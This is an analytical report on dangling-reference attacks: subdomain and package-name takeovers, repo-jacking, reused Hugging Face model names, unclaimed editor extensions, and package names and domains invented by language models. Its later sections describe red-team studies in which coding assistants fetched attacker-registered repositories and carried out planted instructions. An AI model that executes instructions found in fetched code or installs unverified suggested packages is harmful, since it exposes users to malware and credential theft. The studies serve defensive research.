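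The 332,710 subdomains in the CDN survey include sites in normal use. A stranger can't necessarily take these over, but may be able to hide malicious traffic behind their good reputations, because the CDN doesn't properly check who controls a domain. Only 1,449 subdomains were dangling, so quoting the larger figure as a count of possible subdomain takeovers overstates it by a factor of more than 200.

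Researchers also disagree on how to tell that a resource is gone. Earlier teams sent signals to an IP address and assumed it was free if nothing answered. Frieß and colleagues compared three such tests on cloud-hosted domain names they knew attackers had hijacked. They found that 72% answered a ping, 93% accepted a connection on the usual web ports, and 89% responded to a full web request. A survey that relied on pings would have wrongly classed the other 28% as free. Testing the ports can cause the opposite error, because one shared server may accept connections for thousands of sites, including some that no longer exist.

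Apart from the last row, the table counts opportunities for abuse. Frieß and colleagues looked for actual abuse. They had been monitoring cloud-hosted names of large organisations since January 2020, and got their first clue by accident when some long-silent subdomains began responding again. The new pages all carried similar maintenance notices in various languages, with thousands of other pages behind them. The team turned the telltale words, scripts and changes in size into signatures, tested these against clean websites, and searched for matches over three years.

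The 20,904 cases affected 31% of Fortune 500 companies. One organisation lost more than 100 subdomains. Many hijacks ended within 15 days, but a third lasted more than 65 days. About 75% of the pages the team collected were search-engine spam, much of it for gambling. The spam used the reputation of an old domain to rank higher in search results. The team also found cookie theft, fraudulent certificates and malware.

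The total is best read as a minimum. The signatures came from pages that looked alike, so the method is good at finding mass-produced spam but would easily miss a stranger who copied the old site and quietly collected cookies. The true share of spam is therefore probably below 75%, though by an unknown amount.

Criminals have continued these takeovers since the study's data ended in 2023. Hackread's *Hazy Hawk Attack Spotted Targeting Abandoned Cloud Assets Since 2023* describes a group that took over subdomains of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and targeted universities, governments and large firms. According to Infoblox's *Hazy Hawk*, the group exploits dangling CNAME records and sends visitors to fake antivirus pages, technical-support scams and malware.

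In every hijack that Frieß and colleagues found, the attacker could choose the resource's name. They found no takeovers of numerical addresses, although their method would have included them, and concluded that criminals did not think the effort worthwhile. *Researchers Took Over Five US Treasury Subdomains for $3 Each* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the security firm Intruder obtained Amazon addresses that the Treasury's DNS records still pointed to. A 48-hour sweep produced 28 takeovers. The Treasury's five subdomains have since been fixed, and Intruder says that nobody accessed government data, but Amazon does not plan to change how it reassigns addresses. Cost no longer explains why criminals would avoid the method, although the case doesn't show that they have adopted it.

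### Names that look free and names that look safe

A cloud provider may refuse to let anyone claim a resource name even when DNS returns no address for it. Surana and Gamazo Sanchez found that Azure rejects storage names containing certain reserved or trademarked words. Microsoft also reserves the names of some deleted web apps. According to AWS, a deleted bucket's name may become available only after a delay, or never. Microsoft and Amazon have also blocked names that researchers reported to them. A survey that counts every failed lookup as a possible takeover will therefore report too many.

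Automatic checks also make the opposite and more dangerous mistake of reporting no problem once a stranger has claimed the name, as they do with lapsed domains. Visiting the page may not reveal the hijack either. Some of the hijackers in the 2024 study showed visitors only a maintenance notice, and others showed their spam only to search engines. A valid certificate is weak evidence that a name is safe, since 18.2% of the hijacked names had one. If the record points to an IP address, the new holder may be an ordinary customer who doesn't know that another organisation's DNS record still points there.

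An organisation can avoid most of this guesswork for its own DNS records by checking whether each target still exists in its cloud accounts. A customer whose script downloads a file from another company's bucket cannot see that company's accounts. The customer can ask the company whether it still holds the bucket, or check the file against a signature or hash that the company published elsewhere.

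## Checking package names and usernames

Anyone can see on the registry's public site whether a package name or username is taken, so these names are easier to check than storage buckets. As with domains, though, the public record doesn't show who still uses a name, and often doesn't show whether its holder has changed. Two research teams registered unclaimed package names and counted the downloads. In both studies, a few names received nearly all of the downloads.

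### Commands that were never packages

JavaScript developers often run tools through npx, a program that comes with npm. npx runs the command they type if it is already installed. Otherwise, it looks on npm for a package with the same name as the command, asks for confirmation, then downloads and runs it. This goes wrong when a package and its command have different names. The command openapi-generator-cli, for example, comes from a package called @openapitools/openapi-generator-cli. Instructions that give only the command work for people who have installed the tool, but for anyone else, npx looks for a package that perhaps nobody has ever published.

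In *npx Confusion*, a study for the security company Aikido, Eriksen describes finding in July 2025 that a database library's documentation gave a command for which npm had no package. Eriksen then looked for more such commands across npm. Aikido registered 14 of the missing names that month and had registered 128 by the end of January 2026. Over the seven months, these packages drew 121,539 downloads. The npx prompt shows a package's name and version but not its publisher or age, so users had little chance of noticing that something was wrong.

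Three names received 96,103 of the downloads, or 79%. Eriksen lists seven more, with counts from 4,641 down to 106 and a total of 11,692. The other 118 names share the remaining 13,744, about 116 each. Eriksen estimates that security scanners and mirrors download every npm release 60 to 100 times. Most of the 118 therefore had few real followers, if any, and a name with two releases could owe its whole count to scanners and mirrors. On a similar list of 128 dangling names, fixing the top three would remove about 79% of the traffic, and fixing the top ten would remove 89%.

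The low counts are weaker evidence than they look, because Aikido registered 114 of the 128 names only in January, so the counts for those names cover a few weeks at most. Eriksen gives separate counts for only 14 names, presumably the ones registered in July. One of these had 805 downloads in about half a year, or roughly 30 a week. If Aikido had registered it in January, nobody could have distinguished its users from the scanners by the end of the month. The 114 may well include other names with few downloads but regular users. They are unlikely to include another very heavily downloaded one, since they had about 13,400 downloads in total and scanners probably caused at least half of those.

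Eriksen reports that downloads grew, with a peak of 4,236 on 16 January 2026. The bulk registration may also have distorted this trend and caused part of the peak, because publishing 114 new packages would by itself cause between 6,800 and 11,400 downloads that month.

Ranking the names by number of references would not have shown which were downloaded most. One name appeared in 246 npm packages and had 805 downloads, while another appeared in 28 and had 32,110. A third appeared in no npm packages, and its 314 downloads apparently came from documentation alone.

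Eriksen's main worry was a hostile package with an install script that copies access keys. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (Schmidt, Gegenhuber et al., 2026) reports that npm stopped running install scripts by default in version 12, released in July 2026. This helps less with npx, which is meant to run the package it fetches.

The missing names in Aikido's study came from human authors. Language models also invent package names, which have a different pattern of demand.

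### Packages that their owners deleted

A deleted package may still be installed on many machines, and their users may try to update it. *Revival Hijack*, a 2024 study by the software security company JFrog, tested this with one of the company's own packages on PyPI. After a new owner took over the name, pip listed the new owner's package as an ordinary update and installed it without a warning.

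JFrog counted about 120,000 deleted names on PyPI that anyone could register. After removing malware and spam, it kept only packages that had either passed 100,000 downloads or been active for more than six months, which left about 22,000. Even a package with a dozen users meets the second condition after seven months of activity, so the 22,000 names have some history but are not necessarily still in use.

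In late May 2024 JFrog registered 66 of the most downloaded deleted names and published empty packages under them. Three months later these had almost 200,000 downloads. jaydebeapi3 accounted for 178,359 of them, about 89%. The second most downloaded name had 7,748 and the tenth had 395. The Python plugin of a popular code editor was still recommending jaydebeapi3 five years after its owner had deleted it.

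Past popularity was a bad guide to present demand, and the editor's recommendation mattered far more. One of the 66 packages had more than 10 million downloads before its owner deleted it in 2018, yet it did not reach the top ten, while jaydebeapi3 had only about 620,000.

JFrog calls its figures conservative because they count only new installations. It gave the empty packages a very low version number so that existing users would not receive them as updates. But it did not subtract scanners and mirrors, which could account for much of a total like 395. Correcting for either factor would not change the result for the top name.

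At least one real attack of this kind has happened. On 30 March 2024 the owner deleted pingdomv3, a package for a website monitoring service. Almost immediately a new account published the same code under the same name with a higher version number. On 12 April that account added code that fetched and ran further instructions, but only if it was running on Jenkins, a system that builds and tests software automatically. JFrog's scanners caught the change the same day, and PyPI removed the package and banned the name. The attacker's server returned nothing when JFrog queried it, so the purpose of the attack is unknown.

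JFrog reported the general problem to PyPI in June 2024. PyPI replied that it warns owners and that nobody can replace a version already published. It added that its community had been discussing a policy change since July 2022 without reaching a conclusion. In 2025 PyPI began to include a project's status in the data that installation tools read, and introduced its checks for expired email domains. Neither measure stops a stranger from taking a deleted name. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency team, wrote in March that this was still possible, and pointed to a second package whose name somebody had tried to hijack after its author removed it.

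### Renamed and deleted accounts

Usernames pose a problem that package names don't, because an address can keep working after its owner has given it up. GitHub redirects old addresses to new ones, and so does Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, when a model moves between accounts. People who follow an old link see no error, so they have no reason to update it.

| What the old holder did | What the old address returns | When a stranger can take the username |
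|---|---|---|
| Renamed a GitHub account | The right repository, through a redirect | Immediately |
| Deleted a GitHub account | An error | After 90 days |
| Moved a model to a new Hugging Face account and deleted the old one | The right model, through a redirect | Once the old account is gone |
| Deleted a Hugging Face account with its models | An error | Once the account is gone |

The two rows with redirects are more dangerous. A deletion breaks things, so somebody may investigate. With a redirect, a follower could notice no change until they receive the stranger's code, and then only if it behaves differently from the original.

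GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) explains why the company rates the risk as low. GitHub retires heavily used names, so a stranger can only take over less-used repositories. Most developers also get their software from package indexes such as npm and PyPI, which require the package owner's login to publish each new version. GitHub doesn't retire every old name because that would inconvenience users for little gain in security.

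The post also describes an exception involving Packagist, the PHP package index, which used to copy new versions from GitHub automatically. In May 2022 a researcher took over a GitHub repository and used it to get a changed package onto the index without anyone's password. Packagist has since blocked this method. Projects that fetch code straight from GitHub, including many automated build scripts and Go programs, remain exposed.

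### How many GitHub addresses are free

Aqua Security's *GitHub Dataset Research Reveals Millions Potentially Vulnerable to RepoJacking* gives the largest figure. According to SC Media, Aqua's researchers took 125 million repository names from the logs of June 2019, sampled 1.25 million and found that 36,983 of them, nearly 3%, were open to takeover. At that rate, the full list would contain about 3.7 million. But most repositories have few users other than their authors, so Aqua's figure shows how many names are free to claim but gives almost no indication of how many people would be harmed.

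Schmidt and colleagues studied CocoaPods, an index that describes libraries for iPhone apps and links to their code. Of 83,632 linked GitHub repositories, 5,056 (6%) had abandoned addresses. They checked by hand the 236 addresses that redirected to a repository with at least 100 stars, and GitHub would have let them take 186 of these (79%). They stopped before creating any repository because that would have permanently broken the redirect for every app that relied on it.

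They then looked for the affected libraries in 9,212 iPhone apps and found them in 80, less than 1%. Those apps used only 49 of the 5,137 libraries with abandoned addresses, so here too most free names had no visible users. The few that did could matter a great deal, because three of the 80 apps have more than 100 million installations each, judging by their Android versions. CocoaPods keeps local copies of libraries, so a stranger's code would reach only developers who downloaded the library for the first time or had cleared their copies.

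These results count against part of GitHub's argument. Among the free addresses, 42 belonged to repositories with more than 1,000 stars, so the affected projects were not all minor. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that the owners renamed their accounts before the projects were popular enough for GitHub to retire the old names. If so, a project's old address stays unprotected even if the project later becomes popular.

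GitHub's rule worked better for Go. From the dependency lists of 2,811 popular projects, the researchers extracted 4,520 GitHub usernames and found 30 that anyone could register. GitHub had retired the relevant repository names under 23 of them, leaving seven exposed. These seven affected well-known software, including an Amazon project, and the researchers registered all of them. Go normally fetches packages through a central Google server that keeps copies, so a package can keep working after its author's account has disappeared. The researchers think these copies may also keep GitHub's own download counts too low to trigger retirement.

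In response to the CocoaPods findings, GitHub said that the redirects are intentional, pointed again to its retirement rule and added that it warns users who rename or delete an account. Google opened two tickets about Go, closing the one on expired domains as "working as intended" and leaving the one on GitHub names open. CocoaPods plans to stop accepting new versions by the end of 2026. That will protect against hijacked owner accounts, but the frozen index will still point to the same GitHub addresses.

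AI agents depend on such addresses too. Many agents connect to outside tools through MCP servers, programs named after a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Several public directories list these servers, mostly with links to GitHub. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found 212 listings in four directories whose GitHub account no longer existed, and 304 that worked only through a redirect from an abandoned username. In 139 of the redirected cases, the developer had listed the server again under the new username, so the directory showed both addresses.

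These counts are probably too high. Li and Gao treated a username as available if GitHub had no account under it, so they also counted names still in the 90-day holding period and repository names that GitHub has retired. Manual checks ruled out about a fifth of the popular candidates in the CocoaPods study and three quarters in the Go study.

A reader can check a single GitHub link by comparing the number GitHub assigned to the original repository with the number of the one now at the link. According to GitHub, this number stays the same when the owner renames the repository, and a stranger's replacement has a different one. This works only if the reader recorded the number while the link was still good. A link to an exact version of the code, identified by its hash, is safe without any check, because a stranger can't produce different code with the same hash. Only 33 of the 5,137 affected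 CocoaPods libraries used such links in every version.

### AI models under reused names

Programs that download a model from Hugging Face usually identify it by the account name followed by the model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a study for the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for models whose original account was gone. They found some in the catalogues that Google and Microsoft cloud customers use to launch models. Google's catalogue still marked such models as verified.

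The researchers registered one abandoned account name from each catalogue and uploaded a model containing code that would give them remote control. It worked on both platforms. On Google's cloud they reached a closed-off container with limited access. On Microsoft's they obtained the permissions of the service that ran the model, which an attacker could use to gain initial access to a customer's account. They then removed the code. A customer in this position would never have visited Hugging Face and could have judged the model only from the cloud provider's catalogue.

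They also found references to reusable names in thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known. They don't estimate how often anyone runs that code, so the number can be compared with Aqua's but not with a count of downloads.

Google has scanned its catalogue daily since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks models whose author has disappeared. They say they also discussed the problem with Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no change at either company and conclude that the risk remains.

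### Editor extensions and an Outlook add-in

Several cases from 2026 involve extension stores. Cursor, Windsurf and other code editors with built-in AI are based on Microsoft's VS Code, but Microsoft's licence bars them from its extension store. They use Open VSX instead, which is run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. Many extensions exist only in Microsoft's store, so their names are unclaimed on Open VSX.

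*A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, published by the security company Koi in January 2026, found that Cursor, Windsurf and Google's editor had kept VS Code's list of recommended extensions. An editor might detect a database on the user's machine and suggest an extension that nobody had published on Open VSX. Koi registered six such names and uploaded clearly labelled placeholders, which more than 1,000 developers still installed. Cursor fixed its list within about a week, and Windsurf never replied. Google twice refused to treat the report as a flaw in its editor, then accepted it and finished its fix on 1 January.

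In July 2026 Pluto Security described a related weakness in the feature that imports a user's extensions from VS Code. The editors it tested read the extensions' names and download whatever Open VSX has under those names, rather than copying the files. Cursor and Windsurf do so without a warning. Pluto found that throwaway accounts on Open VSX had claimed the names of 150 established extensions, most of them within a few days of each other. None of the extensions uploaded under those names contained malicious code, and many were identical to the originals except for one change that made them start whenever the editor did. Whoever held the names could have sent out a harmful update later, since the editors install updates automatically. Open VSX removed all 150 after Pluto's report.

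In the Outlook case the attacker did harm people. AgreeTo was a meeting scheduler that Microsoft approved for its add-in store in December 2022. Such an add-in is essentially a web address that Outlook opens in a side panel, and Microsoft reviewed the listing but did not keep checking the page behind it. After the developer abandoned the project, its address at a hosting company became available, and an attacker claimed it and put up a fake Microsoft login page. In February 2026 Koi gained access to the data the attacker had collected and found more than 4,000 victims. But the same attacker ran at least 12 sets of phishing pages imitating various companies, and Koi doesn't separate out the victims who came through Outlook, so that total is an upper limit for the add-in.

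### Downloads, registrations and victims

Download counts can also be forged. One of the 150 extensions showed 1.5 million downloads after 16 days, while the original took years to reach 962,000 in Microsoft's store. Pluto itself registered an unclaimed name, for an extension with about 115,000 installations in Microsoft's store, and recorded 288 downloads in six days. That is a more realistic guide to how many downloads one such name attracts, though it may also include downloads by scanners. Pluto's headline figure of 46 million counts installations of the genuine extensions from Microsoft's store, not how many people received a copy from Open VSX.

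Attackers are just as hard to count, because researchers claim names in much the same way. JFrog took 66 deleted names in eight days, which would look like the start of a campaign to anyone watching the index. Some researchers also upload working test code, hoping for a bug bounty, which many companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. According to OpenSourceMalware, which collects reports of malicious packages, such researchers were responsible for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, a shared public database, between October 2024 and January 2025. That range covers malicious packages of every kind, so the share among claimed dangling names could be higher or lower.

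Some cases remain unclear even after investigation. A campaign of nearly 300 packages in 2026 resembled bounty research in that it included packages without harmful code and used version numbers high enough to outrank genuine releases. But other packages in the campaign openly stole passwords, and one researcher linked the campaign to Russia. The 150 editor extensions did no harm before their removal, but they used forged download counts and a separate invented identity for nearly every name, which is hard to explain as research. By contrast, JFrog used one clearly named account and empty packages.

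Schmidt and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity in their own work. In February 2025 they began publishing test packages on CocoaPods under names that companies used internally, a form of dependency confusion. A month later someone else started doing the same. When the researchers wrote to the address on those packages, the person replied that they were trying to earn bug bounties.

That experiment is also one of the few to measure how often an unregistered name leads to code running inside a company. The researchers had found unregistered names in the apps of 34 companies that allow such tests, and their code ran at nine of them, including Microsoft. The true share is probably higher, because they tested only some of the names and the code could run only if a developer updated the app's libraries during the test.

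## Checking names that language models invent

An unregistered package name in documentation reaches only the people and programs that read it. A language model can suggest the same unregistered name to people who ask similar questions, even if they have never read the same page. Slopsquatting means registering such names to reach whoever installs what a model suggests. Researchers have measured fairly well how often models invent names, but know much less about how often anyone installs one.

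### Why models repeat the same invented names

A language model builds its answer from small pieces of text, choosing each because it is likely to follow what came before. It doesn't check a package registry unless it has a search tool and uses it. Package names follow conventions, so a name made of familiar parts can be a very likely continuation even if nobody has published a package under it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes how a model apparently merged the names of two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into react-codeshift, which did not exist.

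Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, leave open exactly why models invent package names, but their data are evidence against two simple explanations. Misspelling explains few of the names, since only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, and nearly half were six or more characters away. Deleted packages explain almost none, since only 133 of 76,489 invented names had belonged to a package that its owner later removed. The deleted names that JFrog counted on PyPI are therefore an almost entirely separate problem from the names that models invent. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% were real packages for the wrong language, on npm instead of PyPI.

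A name that a model invents once and never again has no further followers, so a stranger gains nothing by claiming it. To find out how often names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and put each to the model ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never did. (These are shares of names that a model had already invented once, so they don't apply to ordinary prompts.)

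An invented name that a model produces repeatedly works like a broken link in a popular tutorial, because many people receive the same name at different times. No file contains the name, but anyone with access to the model can learn it in advance. Making the model's output less random lowers the overall rate of invented names, but it can't remove a name that is itself the most likely continuation.

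### Rates in 2024 and 2026

Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models that were current in early 2024. The samples yielded 2.23 million package mentions, and 19.7% of these named packages that did not exist. There were 205,474 different invented names. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. All three commercial models came from OpenAI. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate of any model, at 3.59%.

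In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five newer models the same prompts in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov checked each name against the live indexes. A name counted as missing only if two separate methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name still counted as invented if somebody registered it after the model produced it.

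| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Prompts that got no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the next because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts. An empty answer can't contain an invented name. The share of answers is the better measure of how often a user can expect a bad name, and it differs between the two languages. It ranges from 3.85% to 5.88% for Python, or roughly one answer in 17 to 26, and is about 1% or less for JavaScript.

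The best models of 2024 and 2026 invent about the same share of the package names they mention, but the comparison is rough. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking the model which packages the code needed, while Churilov took them from the code and its installation commands. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates of invented names.

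In 2026, Python has a higher rate of invented names than JavaScript for all five models, the reverse of the 2024 result. The counting method could explain part of the reversal. In Python, the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it, and Churilov's list of such pairs covers only about 1,157 common cases. If a pair is not on the list, the name used to load the package still counts as invented.

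Churilov also finds that the gap between commercial and open models has disappeared at the frontier, but this finding rests on one open model, DeepSeek V3.2. Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Giving the models retrieved information about real packages reduced this to 11.5%. A small model run on a laptop is therefore likely to invent packages at a rate closer to the open-model rate of 2024 than to Churilov's 4% or 5%.

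### The 104 shared names

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. Each of the 104 came up 26 times on average, while the other names averaged fewer than two mentions each. A few names also account for much of the total in the download counts for missing commands and deleted packages.

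In the 2024 study, 81% of invented names came from only one of the 16 models. A stranger who claimed one of those names could reach only that model's users, whereas claiming one of the 104 names shared by four companies' models could reach the users of all four. Churilov suggests that separate companies' models invent the same name because they learn from many of the same tutorials, some of which call a package by an informal name, and because they extend naming habits to cases where those habits don't hold. If that is right, retraining one company's model won't stop the others from suggesting the name.

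Not all 104 names are free to claim, because four are in a section of npm that belongs to one organisation and the package indexes' rules block some others. More than half of the 104 are one character away from a registered package, so the shared names look more like misspellings than invented names did in 2024. But with about 4.2 million names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI, many short names are now close to a real one by chance.

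Earlier versions of Churilov's paper put the number of shared names at 127, and people still quote that figure. Churilov withdrew it in November 2026 for two main reasons. He had compared the models' names with old package lists, which lacked anything published since, and he had counted correct code as wrong. For example, a Python program that uses the package scikit-learn loads it under the name sklearn, so searching for a package called sklearn may turn up an error that the model never made.

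The count of 127 was also wrong, because the stored data contained 139 names. Of these, 26 came only from correct loading statements, five belonged to packages that already existed, one was an extraction error, and three could not be settled, which leaves 104. The same corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

People do try to install packages by their loading names, and when they do, the distinction between the two kinds of name stops mattering. Bagmar and Saraf note in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) that the name sklearn belongs to a harmless placeholder on PyPI that tells users to install scikit-learn instead, yet it still gets about 1.7 million downloads a month. Churilov therefore kept a loading name in the count if a model had ever told the user to install it.

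### Whether anyone registers the names

Churilov also provides some evidence of what happens when a list of invented names becomes public. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that monitors packages. The next day, the list went into the study's public code repository by mistake. It stayed there until 7 November, and somebody else's public copy still exists.

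If publication attracts registrations, strangers should have claimed the published names more often than similar names that stayed private. Churilov wrote down the groups and the test before looking at any registry. The main test compared the published names with 128 unpublished names that four of the five models had invented, matched by length and by how often they occurred. Among the names that could be matched, strangers had registered none of the 87 published ones and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

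Within about six months, 25 of the study's 2,282 invented names had gained a holder. These were one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group.

These results rule out a rush on the published names, but not a smaller effect. With groups of this size, the test could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 10.5%. The margin of error allows for an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points, so the leak could have tripled a rate of 1% undetected. The leak was also obscure, with 20 downloads of the archived copy, and a list that made the news might have a different effect.

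The 1% is also hard to interpret because Churilov did not follow a comparison set of equally plausible names that no model suggests. New packages appear on both indexes all the time, so some of the 25 registrations may have had nothing to do with language models. Not all of them were attacks, either. One package carried malware, which npm removed. The publisher of another described it as a reservation, and a third, which took the only published name that anyone registered, was empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

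The models in the study also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the indexes had since removed. Churilov calls these names natural targets. Thirteen of them now pose little danger because npm holds them with its own placeholders. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are simply gone. It is unclear why the models suggest these names. The attackers may have chosen names that people and models tend to guess, or the models may have learned the names from text written while the packages were online.

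### An invented command in 237 repositories

Once somebody saves a model's answer in a file, the invented name spreads like any other dangling reference. Eriksen traced react-codeshift to a single change to a public GitHub repository on 17 October 2025, which added 47 skill files written by a language model. At least two of them contained instructions for agents to run the missing package through npx. By the time Eriksen claimed the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained the command, apparently without anyone having checked whether the package existed. About 100 were direct copies of the original, one user had put it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese.

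Eriksen published an empty package under the name. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, no more than scanners and mirrors usually cause. Those downloads normally stop after the first day, but this package got between one and four a day for the next five days, 12 in all.

Eriksen attributes those 12 to AI agents following the skill files. This inference is reasonable because the command appeared mainly in files written for agents, but npm's counts don't identify who downloaded a package or why. A person could have copied the command from one of those files, and a late scanner could account for one or two. Even if Eriksen is right about all 12, the 237 repositories produced between two and three downloads a day, so most of the copies were probably idle.

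### New repositories and oddly named skills

Models also invent addresses for code repositories and names for skills. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls claiming such names HalluSquatting. Its abstract gives rates of up to 85% for repositories and up to 100% for skills, and news reports tend to repeat such figures.

An "up to" figure is the highest result among the combinations the researchers tried. It tends to rise as they try more combinations, and it doesn't show how common the worst case is. The paper's averages are more informative, though they also depend on what the researchers chose to test.

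For repositories, they gave six models only a project's name and asked for the command to copy it from GitHub. To answer correctly, the model had to know the username of the project's owner. With ten popular projects created in 2025, the models gave a wrong address 92.4% of the time. With five famous projects from 2018 or earlier, they did so 0.9% of the time. The likely reason is that the models had seen the old projects in training and not the new ones. (The average for new projects is higher than the "up to 85%" in the abstract, so the 85% must refer to some narrower measure.)

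Most wrong addresses were of no use to a stranger, because many contained the username of an unrelated person who already had an account and others contained an obvious placeholder. Only 27% of the answers about new projects contained a username that nobody held, ranging from 2.8% to 58% across projects. How often users would get wrong addresses depends on which projects they ask about. If one request in ten concerned a new project like these and the rest concerned famous old ones, about 10% of the addresses would be wrong, and fewer than 3% would contain a username that a stranger could register.

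For skills, the researchers asked an AI assistant to install 14 skills by name, ten times each. In 127 of 140 attempts (91%), it tried to install a name that nobody had claimed. But the researchers had picked these 14 because the assistant was likely to get their names wrong. Half contained a word that assistants tend to drop, and the other half had a public title that differed from the identifier used for installation. A random sample of the marketplace's more than 56,000 skills might give a much lower rate. Still, one of the 14 was the marketplace's second most downloaded skill. In 40 attempts across four models, the assistant never installed it, and in 38 of them it chose the same unclaimed name.

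### Invented web domains

The largest count comes from *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 study of web domains by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. The team sent 685,339 prompts about 913 well-known brands to two small, inexpensive models from 2025, asking for things like a company's billing page or developer portal. The models returned 2.1 million different web addresses, of which 37% led nowhere. These yielded about 250,000 unregistered domains, or about 270 per brand.

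The figure has two weaknesses. The team designed its prompts to exploit known failings, such as a model's tendency to accept that a page exists because the question assumes it, so ordinary questions would presumably produce fewer invented addresses. The total also conflicts with the team's breakdown, in which 89% of the dead addresses were invented pages or subdomains under domains that somebody already held, so a stranger couldn't register them. The remaining 11%, about 87,630 addresses, contain at most that many different domains, so the true number free to claim may be about a third of the published one, or less.

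Unit 42 then watched for new registrations. In five cases, somebody registered a domain between 23 and 51 days after the models produced it. Most of these domains soon hosted fake sites, including a copy of a postal service's online shop that stole payment details. The team takes this as proof that criminals are exploiting invented domains.

The overlap between the names models invent and the domains criminals register is poor evidence that models are sending victims to these sites. Criminals who want to imitate a postal service choose names that sound official, and models tend to produce the same kind of name. The maker of the fake shop built it with an AI coding assistant, but that doesn't show where the domain name came from. In a sixth case, criminals had registered the domain 11 months before the models produced it. With so many names on the watchlist, criminals would probably register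 a few even if none of them had ever asked a model for one. The overlap is still useful to defenders, who may get some weeks' warning.

The models also recommended some addresses that were already dangerous. Threat databases listed 13,229 of the 2.1 million as malicious, or 0.6%.

### What a lookup catches

Churilov's rates describe models that answer from memory. An agent that looks a name up first can do much better. Spira and colleagues repeated their requests in Cursor CLI, a coding assistant with web search. The address was right 93.4% of the time when the assistant searched before copying a project, but in only 4 of 442 cases when it did not search.

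Whether the assistant searches depends on the model and the wording of the request, so a single rate for "AI agents" would hide large differences. With Gemini 3 Flash, the assistant searched in 99% of runs when the user told it to copy the project, but in only 2% when the user asked it to print the command for doing so. In the same assistant, Claude Opus 4.5 gave no wrong addresses for the new projects, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, searched less than a third of the time and gave wrong addresses 71.5% of the time on average.

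The simplest check for a package name is whether the index lists it. If it doesn't, the suggestion is wrong, and the name should be removed from any code or documentation before a stranger claims it. If the index does list it, a stranger may already have claimed it. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a filter that combined this lookup with a score based mainly on who maintains a package and whether it links to its source code. With small Llama models, half of the 179 suggestions the filter flagged existed on PyPI.

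This doesn't mean that half were traps, because a single name, under which programs load a popular image library, accounts for 36 of the 90 flags on existing packages. The flags were also based on packages' public details, not on a search for malicious code. But the result confirms that a lookup alone lets through packages the user never meant to install. A better check is to get the installation name from the real project's website or repository. A package's first release date also helps. If a model recommends a package as the standard tool for an old task but it first appeared last month, it is probably not the one described in the model's training data.

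Asking a model to check the name is less reliable. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could tell real names from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy, which still leaves many errors. Using a second model from the same family helps little. When Raj and Sahu's first model kept suggesting flagged packages, they passed the prompt to a larger Llama model, which also failed on 71 of 85 prompts.

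The results also depend heavily on the wording of the request. After a second try, the small model still named a flagged package in 0% to 10% of cases on routine programming tasks, but in 40% to 73% on prompts designed to make it invent something. An average over both kinds of prompt therefore depends on the proportion of each in the test set.

### From suggestion to installation

A user comes to harm only if a stranger has claimed the invented name and the user or an agent installs the package, so a rate of 4% or 5% of package mentions doesn't measure the chance of harm. Churilov measured neither step for agents. The newest of the five models dates from March 2026, so the rates may not hold for models released since.

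Bagmar and Saraf tested only the installation step. They put wrong package names in the setup instructions of small software projects, then simply asked AI coding agents to install everything. Across nine combinations of tool and model, the agents caught obvious misspellings in nearly every run. They were less reliable when the wrong name was a plausible variant, such as the right words without the hyphen, and the result depended on the tool as well as the model. None of the four tools automatically checked whether a package existed or where it came from. Names that models invent usually sound plausible, so they are probably closer to such variants than to obvious misspellings.

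Spira and colleagues tested every step, but for only one project. They registered the wrong address that models most often gave for it, put test instructions there, and asked six coding assistants to copy the project by name. Depending on the assistant, 35% to 100% of 20 attempts fetched the researchers' version, and 20% to 65% ended with the assistant carrying out the planted instructions. These rates are near the upper end of what a user would encounter, because the researchers chose a new project whose address models usually get wrong.

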